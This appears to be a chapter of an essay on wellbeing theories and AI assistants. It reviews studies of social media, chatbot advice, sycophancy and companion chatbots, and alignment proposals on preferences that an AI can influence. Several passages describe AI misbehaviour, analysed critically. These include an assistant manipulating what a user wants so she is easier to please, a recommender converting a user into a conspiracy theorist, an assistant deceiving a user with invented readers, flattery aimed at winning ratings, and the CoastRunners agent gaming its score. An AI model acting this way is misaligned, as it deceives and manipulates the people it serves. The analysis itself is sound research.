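Satisfying preferences might be a good policy even if none of these repairs works. Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that wellbeing doesn't consist in satisfied preferences, since people want some things for other people's sake and make mistakes. But someone's preferences can be reliable evidence of what is good for her if she is concerned with her own interests and judges reasonably well what will serve them. Economists can then use preferences without deciding which theory of wellbeing is correct.

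A person's preferences are good evidence of her welfare when she is thinking of herself and judging well, and both conditions vary from one choice to the next. If Ana has visited two flats and wants the quieter one, her preference is good evidence. Her willingness to lose sleep and money over her sister's business is poor evidence, because she isn't thinking of herself. Her preferences at ten in the evening are also poor evidence, because although she is thinking only of herself, she is tired and judges badly. *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (Hausman, 2012) concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that aren't good evidence of welfare.

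Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of wellbeing, or at least the best we have. This is hard to show without a theory of wellbeing to check them against. We might begin with cases where theories of wellbeing agree, such as illness and pain, or look at how people fare after they choose. But evidence from those cases may not carry over to choices where the theories disagree.

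*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the older view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, provided that they are well informed. Both sides would distrust an uninformed choice, and they disagree only about cases like the grass-counter, whose preferences remain strange when she knows all the facts.

The difference between satisfying preferences and making a life go well matters more for an optimiser, because it may be able to change the preferences. A thermometer is good evidence of how warm a room is, but holding a match under it won't heat the room. Similarly, an assistant that treats a person's preferences as evidence of what is good for her has no reason to change them, because a preference that the assistant produced is mostly evidence of its own influence. An assistant whose goal is simply to have satisfied preferences can gain just as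 much by making her easier to please as by giving her what she already wants.

### Early agreement and later parting

For most of the help people need now, such as better health, it hardly matters which theory of wellbeing is right. The choice of theory matters more when technology lets people pursue one kind of wellbeing very precisely. In an example from Forethought, someone who keeps redesigning their life for pleasure might end up in an undifferentiated state of bliss, with hardly any preferences left. A desire theorist would see little value in that life, and might think it was getting worse as the bliss increased.

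It is tempting to conclude that any difference between two measures becomes disastrous under strong optimisation, but some simple statistics show why that is wrong. Let X be how well a plan scores for pleasure and Y how well it scores for Ana's preferences, both in standard deviations above the average plan. If both are normally distributed and their correlation is ρ, the average value of Y among plans where X = x is

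$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] = \rho x$$

Suppose ρ is 0.8. If an assistant searches a million plans and picks the best one for pleasure, X will be about 4.9 and Y will average about 0.8 × 4.9 = 3.9. If it had searched for the best Y directly, it would have reached about 4.9. Aiming at pleasure therefore loses about a fifth of what the assistant could have achieved for her preferences, but the plan it picks still satisfies them far better than an average plan would. With only 100 plans to search, X would be about 2.5 and Y about 2.0. Searching more plans raises both X and Y but widens the gap between them.

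So if two measures are imperfectly correlated, aiming at the wrong one does less good than aiming at the right one, but optimising harder does harm only if there is a trade-off between them or the correlation breaks down. Trade-offs appear when resources run out, as in the earlier example where Ana could get further with her novel only by losing touch with her sister. An assistant might raise her pleasure and fulfil more of her preferences by fixing her sleep, but once her days are full, an extra hour of pure enjoyment may have to replace an hour of something she cares about more.

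The correlation can also fail among extreme plans without anyone noticing. Suppose ten of the million plans involve something like the experience machine and score 8 for pleasure but −5 for preferences. The correlation across all the plans is still 0.80 to two decimal places, but the assistant that maximises pleasure now picks one of those ten. We could not detect this by studying ordinary lives, because nobody has yet lived in such a machine.

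### What an optimiser would do for Ana

An assistant with modest abilities would do much the same for Ana under any of these theories. As it became more capable, its plans would depend more and more on which theory its designers had chosen.

| What the assistant maximises | What it does at first | What it might do with far more power | What it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain | Improves her sleep and eases her worries | Gives her the experience of writing a masterpiece | Whether there is a book |
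| The sum of fulfilled desires | Improves her sleep and frees time for what she wants | Gives her strong desires that it can fulfil every day | Whether she would have chosen those desires |
| Her preferences about her life as a whole | Improves her sleep and protects time for the novel and her sister | Arranges the life she would choose, if she has a ranking | Passing moods and wishes |
| A list of goods | Improves her sleep and gets her writing and seeing people | Fills her days with achievement, knowledge and friendship | Whether she enjoys any of it |

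The assistants' plans for her health, sleep and money would overlap for years, but they would disagree about the videos almost immediately. A hedonistic assistant would keep the videos if she enjoyed them and look for something more pleasant if they only numbed her. An assistant adding up desires would keep them even if they gave her no pleasure, because it counts each time she satisfies the craving. An assistant following her preferences about her whole life would help her stop if she would rather live without the craving. An assistant working from a list would probably cut back on the videos to leave time for friendship and her writing, unless its designers had also listed idle amusement.

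They would also disagree about deception. Suppose Ana finishes her novel and every publisher turns it down. A very capable assistant could invent an editor who loves the book, along with sales figures and letters from readers, and make sure she never found out. A hedonist has no objection if the deception is perfect and makes her happier. Under the Success Theory it harms her, because she wanted readers and did not want to be deceived. A list theorist would normally count the deception as bad for her even if she had asked for it. If satisfying a desire benefits her only when she is aware that it is satisfied, the invented editor wouldn't benefit her, since she would have no readers to be aware of. On this view, it is much less clear that the lie would harm her.

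Parfit's combined theory would rule out both the invented readers and the three admired novels that bored Ana. To meet that standard, the assistant would have to help her write a book that was worth writing and that she wanted to write. It might also have to let her spend evenings at her desk feeling frustration that the hedonistic assistant would have removed.

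## What studies show about choices, AI use and wellbeing

Theories of wellbeing explain how someone could get what she wants and be no better off, but not how often that happens. To find out, researchers have to measure people's preferences and wellbeing separately and compare them. They have done this with imaginary jobs, social media and, more recently, AI systems that offer advice or company.

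### Choosing the less happy life

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave 2,699 people in the United States imaginary choices. One was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but leaves time for only six. For each choice, most people said both which option would make them happier and which they would choose. The sample combined 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University.

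Asking one person both questions rules out a common explanation for bad choices, which is that people wrongly predict what will make them happy. Someone who would take the better-paid job because she wrongly expects it to make her happier would give the same answer to both questions. Her answers differ only if she would choose the option she expects to make her less happy.

The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. When they differed, they usually differed in the same direction, which careless answers would not explain. In all seven choices between money and something else, such as sleep, friends or a shorter commute, people favoured money more when they were choosing than when they were predicting their happiness. The students' answers show how much depends on the decision:

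| Choice between A and B | Expected to be happier with A but chose B | Expected to be happier with B but chose A |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| A more sociable college or a more selective one | 22% | 3% |
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| A career they are passionate about or a more practical one | 35% | 3% |

These percentages leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way. More than half of the students who thought they would be happier following their passion would still choose the practical career. So if one assistant followed Ana's choices and another followed her predictions of what would make her happy, they would nearly always buy her the same fruit but could easily disagree about whether she should write for a living.

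The students also rated each option on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other aspects raised this only to 41%. For the career choice, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%. Across all the choices, a sense of purpose mattered most after happiness, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and social status.

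Whether these students were choosing badly depends on what wellbeing is. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues interpret similar results as mistakes, in which people give too much weight to things that sound rational, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. A desire theorist could reply that the students simply want other things besides happiness. The students mostly agreed with this view, and only 7% said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they might regret one. But people who make the mistake Hsee describes may not recognise it.

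Lack of self-control could also explain some of the mismatches. When Benjamin and colleagues asked people what they would want themselves to choose, the answer differed from their actual choice 28% of the time. The main results held without these cases.

Nobody in the study had to take a job, and people may choose differently when the money is real. Asking the same people both questions may also have encouraged them to give different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between the answers fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. But asking only one version of each choice misses people who would have given conflicting answers if the amounts of money had been different. Some of the Denver patients chose between an easier life and lasting fame at three levels of income. Among those who answered consistently, 22% had a mismatch at one or more levels, compared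 with an average of 12% at any single level.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

People can also be wrong about what will make them happy. One way to check is to change something in their lives and ask how they feel afterwards. In a randomised experiment for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who did spent less time online and more time both watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher wellbeing.

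People who left Facebook in this experiment felt better on average, even though a common economic standard implies that anyone who wants payment for leaving must lose something by it. Economists can measure this preference, the value people put on Facebook, by how much money people would need to be paid to give it up. Adding up these amounts is a common way to estimate how much good a free service does.

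After four weeks off Facebook, people put a lower value on it and continued to use it much less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may therefore overstate how much users benefit. Perhaps people had misjudged what Facebook did for them, and the break corrected the mistake. Or perhaps the break weakened a habit and so changed what they wanted, in which case the later valuation is less clearly the right one. People may also have had good reasons to want Facebook that were unrelated to their mood, such as following the news.

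The participants knew they had left Facebook, so some may have felt better because they expected to. Facebook may also be unusually unpleasant in the weeks before an election. Still, Ana's assistant could use a similar experiment to test its interpretation of her evenings. If she agreed to a month without videos, it could ask her at the end how much she wanted them back. Her answer would be better evidence than another month of watching her choose them, because she would have lived both with and without them.

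### What a feed shows and what its users ask for

Social media companies already run optimisers that learn from people's choices. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or spend at least two minutes on it. This method treats engagement as a revealed preference, much as one of Ana's assistants might treat her two hours of videos.

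Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users went through all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from, and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

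Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than those in a chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), but they liked its political tweets less than the list's, by 0.18. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed much more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.27. They also made readers a little happier, which fits a feed that favours strong feelings of most kinds.

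Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological list, as intended. But users saw almost no improvement in their feed, and the political part of it got worse. This result is milder than value fragility would suggest. The optimiser had a flawed goal and many users, yet people liked its feed about as much as one shaped only by their own choice of whom to follow.

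Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. This feed contained less anger and made people happier. It was also less hostile, but mainly because it dropped attacks on the user's own political side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. An assistant that gave people what they asked for would therefore avoid some of the harm of following their clicks, but it might show them less of what their opponents think.

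The study captured each feed at a single moment, and people rated every tweet, including some they would normally scroll past. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Feelings about a single tweet are also a poor measure of how someone's life is going. Milli and colleagues cite experiments that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for two weeks to three months and found no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side.

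### Advice that people follow

An assistant that gives advice can affect much more of a person's life than a feed can. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the effects of such advice, run largely by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each had one 20-minute conversation with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone what they had done and how they were.

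Of those who discussed a personal problem, about 76% said they had followed the advice, compared with about 60% in the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, since over 60% followed even the most consequential advice. Giving the chatbot details about the person raised the rate from 74% to 78%.

The advice did not make people better off than a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, at least on this measure and after one conversation.

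The users' own ratings would have made the advice look more helpful. People who followed it said it had made them feel better, rating it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. But the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies. A company that asked only its satisfied users whether its assistant's career advice had helped could easily miss that they would have rated a conversation about hobbies just as highly.

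People who followed advice also improved more on the wellbeing score than those who didn't. Again, this was true in both groups, and people who were already prepared to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The evidence on personalisation is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. Personalised advice raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice that wasn't personalised, but it still did no better than talking about hobbies.

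Every group in this trial talked to a chatbot, so the comparison can't show how they would have fared without one. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and a filter removed any messages that looked harmful. The problem in this trial was that people followed reasonable advice and it made no lasting difference, rather than that the advice was dangerous, since only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful.

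Advice may also change what people want. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Soh and colleagues ran first with students and then with a national online sample. Participants spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking with GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked with GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans.

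If Ana became less sure about her novel because the conversation exposed a real doubt, she might be better off, but she might have lost something valuable if the assistant merely listed so many possibilities that any plan looked arbitrary. A questionnaire would show the same drop in commitment in both cases, and a month may be too short to tell them apart.

People don't always accept an AI system's recommendations, though. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted badly justified advice. This gives them some protection against an AI system that justifies its advice badly, but less against one that is good at producing reasons.

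### Flattery and a quarrel with a sister

Suppose Ana's sister repeatedly calls the novel vanity, and the two eventually stop speaking. Ana tells an assistant what happened. The assistant could tell her she was right to be angry, or ask how her sister might describe the quarrel.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, compares AI systems that flatter users with systems that don't. People who received flattering advice were less willing to take steps to repair a conflict. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the system more and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects were not limited to vulnerable people or those with little experience of technology.

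One possible reason is that the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If Ana's assistant never brings up her sister's view, Ana may go on thinking there is nothing to repair, even if the assistant has told her nothing false.

A model trained on ratings like these could learn to take Ana's side, and many models may have done so already. *Tailored to you* reports that Cheng and colleagues found advice from several language models more sycophantic than advice from ordinary people.

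The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, which may not predict whether they later apologise. Repairing a relationship also isn't always good for someone, for instance if the other person is abusive. It is also unclear how much flattery adds to an adviser's influence. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a general measure of sycophancy did not predict whether people followed advice. Flattery alone did, but only in an analysis the researchers ran after seeing the main results.

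### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

One conversation can't show whether people come to depend on an AI system. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers tested whether how much people wanted the chatbot changed separately from how much they liked it, as Berridge thinks happens in addiction.

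Kirk and colleagues controlled how friendly the chatbot was with a steering vector, which is a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Adding it made the model joke, express feelings and show interest in getting to know the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five settings, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking, so they could compare the effects of different levels of warmth, much as a drug trial compares doses.

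In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was about 4 points. Over the month, they rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

To measure attachment, the researchers asked people each week how sad they were when the conversations ended. Users of the warm versions were about 6 points sadder on average. Their sadness also grew faster over the month than other users' did, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. They became more interested in having an AI companion in future, but four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

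Attachment often grows as novelty fades, including in good marriages. But Kirk and colleagues argue that people in healthy relationships also come to feel better understood. In the trial, participants felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the warm versions.

Comparing this result to addiction overstates it. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points in total, and more than half of the narrowing between the warm and cold versions came from people getting used to the cold ones. At the end of the month, people still found the warm versions more engaging. Unlike Parfit's addict, who gets no pleasure from his dose, they still enjoyed the conversations, only a little less than before.

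Even so, the trial shows a problem with learning from people's first impressions. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would overestimate how much more people would enjoy the warm ones a month later. Many companies may already have moved somewhat towards warmer models. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was as relationship-seeking as a model given a little over a quarter of their full dose.

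Enjoyment and attachment were both highest with moderately warm versions, and people reacted less well to the warmest ones. That limits what a company could gain by simply making its chatbot friendlier. But a system that adjusted itself to maximise attachment could stop at the level of warmth that worked best, and perhaps find a different level for each person.

### When the company helps

Some experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week and were less lonely after each session than before it. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so part of the improvement probably came from taking part in the study. But on most days, people who had used the chatbot were less lonely than the control group.

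People also underestimated how much the chatbot would reduce their loneliness. In the Facebook result, by contrast, people highly valued something that left them feeling slightly worse on average. Someone who doesn't expect a chatbot to help may never try one, so an assistant that relied on her choices would conclude that she didn't need the company.

The finding is compatible with the lack of benefit in the longer trial by Kirk and colleagues, because a conversation can make someone less lonely for an evening without changing how lonely she is a month later. Similarly, Luettgau and colleagues found that a chat about hobbies lifted people's wellbeing, but it returned to roughly its starting level within two or three weeks. The loneliness study analysed only people who completed all seven days, which may have left out those who got less from the chatbot.

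The value of temporary relief depends on what it replaces. If Ana talks to a chatbot on nights when she would otherwise be alone, her slightly better evenings are a real benefit, even if the effect doesn't build up over time. But if she would otherwise have phoned her sister, talking to the chatbot could leave her worse off overall.

### What a few weeks can measure

All these studies rely on people's reports of how they feel or how satisfied they are, and the apparent gap between preference and wellbeing depends partly on which of the two researchers ask about. Among the Denver patients who were asked about both choice and wellbeing, choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction 11% of the time and with expected happiness 17% of the time.

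Self-reports also share hedonism's weaknesses. Ana would probably score very well on every questionnaire in these trials if an assistant deceived her with the invented editor and readers. Researchers could also check facts such as whether she has written any pages or seen her sister, but choosing which facts to check requires a view about what is good for her.

Averages can hide large effects on individuals. If one user in ten benefited greatly from an assistant and another one in ten was harmed just as much, the average effect would be zero. Luettgau and colleagues looked for such hidden harm by counting people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse. About 6 to 8% did, but the rate was similar whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby. This is reassuring about a single conversation with people from the general population, but it is weak evidence about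 someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot for hours every day.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The experiment measured loneliness separately from emotional dependence and problematic use, which helps because a person can feel less lonely while becoming more dependent. According to the paper, effects can vary considerably with personality, how much people already socialise, and whether they use the chatbot to cope with loneliness.

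*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to the companion chatbot Replika or to an activity without AI. It proposes that people who want connection more may come to see the chatbot as more human, and that the more human it seems to them, the more it may affect their relationships with other people. If so, the people most likely to seek out a companion chatbot are also the ones it affects most, and a trial with a representative sample would underestimate its effects on typical users.

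Four weeks is also short compared with the things Ana cares about. A novel may take years, and an assistant that helped her write one could lower her mood for months before she had anything to be proud of. Because it would serve her immediate enjoyment, an assistant that found her better videos could do well in a four-week trial but would fail her over ten years.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies tested a powerful optimiser. In the chatbot trials, GPT-4o followed a prompt and the steered model had a fixed level of warmth. Neither searched for whatever would most increase a person's wellbeing or fulfil most of her preferences. Twitter's ranking algorithm did optimise for a measure of people's choices, but it could only reorder posts. None of these systems could rearrange someone's working life, move her to another city or gradually change what she wanted. So the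 small effects in these studies are equally weak evidence against large benefits and large harms from a much more capable assistant.

A more informative trial would give people assistants built on the same model but trained towards different goals, such as return visits, high ratings, what users say they want, or how users say they are doing six months later. Researchers could train several versions of each assistant, some for much longer than others, and follow users for at least a year. If the goals diverge under stronger optimisation, the lives of people using different assistants should differ more as training continues. Otherwise, even the most heavily trained versions should leave people about equally well off.

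The most heavily trained versions would also be the hardest to test on people. Luettgau and colleagues limited their trial to one short conversation partly for ethical reasons, and an ethics committee would probably have serious doubts about a year-long trial of an assistant trained as hard as possible to bring people back. Companies, which already have users, can train assistants for return visits without running such a trial.

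## Aiming AI at something other than current preferences

An assistant that has to satisfy Ana's preferences can succeed by making her easier to please. Some researchers therefore want to aim AI systems at a different target, such as a person's preferences at a particular time, the standards of a good assistant, or a flourishing life.

### When the assistant changes what she wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. It is hard to say which of Alice's requests the assistant should obey. It gets harder if the developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, because soothing her worries about her health may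 satisfy her more than reminding her to eat well. She would then eat badly and feel fine about it, though the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

Most methods for training AI systems assume one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ the person could be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how she judges things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's action a can change both the state of the world s and the person's cognitive state:

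$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Carroll and colleagues' model includes the probability of each possible next situation and next version of the person. Two versions of Ana can give the same evening different scores. If one policy is best by every version's scores, designers can choose it. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which version's scores count.

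It seems natural to let whoever is living through each moment score it, and then add up the scores:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but an AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more by showing him some anyway. The first showing scores −100 because Bob hates it at the time, and each later one scores 100 because by then he loves them. The total is 100 after three showings, so if the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement have a similar objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences when he clicks.

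Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case in which a person can change permanently from one version to another. If the new version's best possible average score is higher than the old version's, every optimal policy makes the change, provided the system plans far enough ahead. The old version's objections only delay when the change pays off. So if Ana would be slightly more satisfied in the long run as someone who wanted only videos, an assistant that planned far enough ahead would turn her into that person.

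Shortening the assistant's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a click immediately but later reduces the user's trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

### Which Ana should judge

Designers could instead choose one version of Ana and let that version judge every plan. Suppose an assistant is considering three plans for Ana's next few years. Each plan would change her, so we need two scores out of 10 for each, one from Ana as she is today and one from Ana as she would be after it.

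| Plan | Ana today | The Ana it would produce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect her writing time | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Find her a job near her sister | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Supply better videos until she wants little else | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

The assistant protects Ana's writing time if today's Ana judges, supplies the videos if the later Ana judges, and finds her the job if it averages the two scores. Averaging produces this compromise only because the scores stop at 10. If the assistant could make Ana love videos so intensely that she scored them 15 on the same scale, their average would be 8 and the assistant would choose them. Averaging also assumes that the two Anas' scores are comparable and should count equally, even though the later Ana may have to live with the result for forty years.

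Judging the assistant by Ana's current preferences removes its incentive to change her mind, which makes this option look safest, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the assistant may then stop her from changing her own mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers record his preferences, the system will keep him one and try to win him back if he starts to have doubts.

Satisfying a person's current preferences can also lead them to lose those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and no longer has the ambition, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves the preference he started with.

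The later Ana is an even worse judge, because the assistant can choose who she will be. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models has this flaw, since people rate an answer after reading it. A model can earn a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

A more cautious option is to use the preferences Ana would have developed without the assistant. This leaves her free to change, but it prevents the assistant from helping her change for the better, which is most of what a tutor or therapist is for.

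Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal is that a system should act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Fixing Ana's sleep would probably pass this test, but protecting her writing time would not, because one possible Ana wants little but videos and would rather the assistant had left her alone. Her objection counts even though she will exist only if the assistant creates her. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing may often be the only policy that passes, as it is in Bob's case.

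Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are tiny, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI system already knows every version of the person and what would produce each one. A real assistant would have a harder task because it wouldn't know this.

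Designers could know the scores perfectly and still not know which version to trust. Suppose the system had introduced Bob to exercise, which he hated the first time and then came to love. The scores could be the same, but most people would think the system had done him a favour.

### Limits on how far she may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should control that influence. They describe preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals and long-term commitments to broad values. Preferences also form partly through people making choices and being asked what they want. People often come to value an option more after they have chosen it, especially if they had no strong preference before. They also like a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate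 rather than its death rate. So the way an assistant asks Ana about her novel could affect how she feels about it.

Kanwal and Tran would have the assistant estimate how well Ana's life is going over the whole time it works with her, counting both satisfied preferences and objective aspects of flourishing. It would then try to raise that estimate within five limits:

- Inner coherence: it should not set her urges, goals and values against one another.
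- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: her preferences should stay fairly close to where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

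These limits would rule out much of what went wrong for Ana earlier. The invented editor and readers would give her false beliefs about her book, and the plan to supply better videos would move her preferences a long way from where they were heading. The cap on influence matters most, because the assistant helps to shape the Ana who looks back at the end. Without that cap, it could shape her to have no regrets.

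Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time t as a distance d between the preferences they would expect Ana to have under the assistant's policy π and under the baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

They cap both the total over time and the distance at any one time. They describe the second cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits how far Ana has moved, so a cap of 1 would let the assistant move her by 1 overnight. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to make Ana adore her novel or abandon it could leave the average unchanged and count as having no influence. Designers could probably fix both problems by limiting the change from one day to the next and comparing the full range of people she might become.

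Choosing the baseline is harder. If the baseline is Ana's life without an assistant, helping her out of a bad habit uses up the influence allowance just as leading her into one would. Kanwal and Tran recognise this problem in cases such as addiction, and suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting. For an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would do. They leave the baseline, the measures and the size of each limit for others to work out, and have not tested the approach.

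### What Gabriel's six targets would do for Ana

Gabriel's six possible targets, listed at the start, would give Ana quite different assistants.

| Target | What the assistant does for Ana | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | Writes the remaining chapters overnight | It takes her too literally |
| Her intentions | Helps her write the book herself | She may intend something unwise |
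| Her revealed preferences | Finds her better videos | Her choices include her mistakes |
| Her informed preferences | Does what she would want if she knew how the videos affected her | She could be fully informed and still want something harmful |
| Her interests | Looks after her sleep, health and friendships | What is good for her may wrong someone else |
| Values | Helps her write, but won't lie to her employer to free up time | People disagree about values |

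Researchers saw literalism in practice when they trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. An AI that followed people's intentions would avoid this, but Gabriel notes that a very fast system may often have to act before anyone has formed an intention for it to follow.

Preferences can also be about other people's lives. Ana's sister would like Ana to stop writing, and if the sister's assistant counted that preference like any other, it would try to discourage Ana. Better information may not change the sister's preference, since on David Hume's view a person can be fully informed and reason perfectly about means while pursuing any end, including a cruel one.

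Gabriel is more sympathetic to aligning AI with people's interests. He thinks people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about which ends are rational, and most accounts include health, security, education, relationships and a sense of self-worth. But an assistant that served only Ana's interests would help her steal whenever stealing was good for her.

He therefore favours principles that combine several targets, so that a person can direct the assistant within limits that protect others. One model is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they like unless they harm someone else. It would stop the assistant from stealing for Ana, but not from supplying four hours of videos a night if she asked, because that would harm mostly her. A designer who wanted to protect her from that would need a further principle. Gabriel thinks designers can choose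 such principles without discovering the true moral theory, as long as they use a fair process that people with different moral beliefs can accept.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong foundation. They reject four claims, which they call preferentist:

1. We can model people well as roughly maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
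2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and judge AI systems by that standard.
3. Aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying her preferences.
4. Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

They object to the first claim partly because people lack the time and memory to maximise anything, and because some of people's values have no common scale. They also think preferences come from a person's reasons and values. Ana prefers writing to videos at breakfast because she thinks the novel is worth writing. A utility function records her preference but not her reason, and an assistant needs to know the reason to see that a ghostwritten novel wouldn't satisfy her.

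They dispute the second claim, arguing that an agent can be rational without a complete ranking and that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

The third claim has a problem when people's preferences change. If Ana stops wanting to write because she has learned that she hates working alone, an assistant can follow her better-informed preferences. But if she gradually loses interest in writing, or deliberately teaches herself to love something else, neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. Adding up her preferences at different times doesn't help much, because somebody would have to choose the weights, and this approach would mean treating her as a series of separate people rather than one person with a life to lead.

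On the fourth claim, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that combining people's preferences may produce a result that is neither fair nor good for them, and that people would have reason to misreport what they want.

They accept learning preferences for small jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a single score can capture this. They think it is a mistake to use the same method for an assistant that helps run someone's life. They also point out that people who rate language models usually judge whether an answer follows the instructions or is helpful and harmless, rather than reporting their own overall preferences. This is closer to judging whether the model is doing its job properly.

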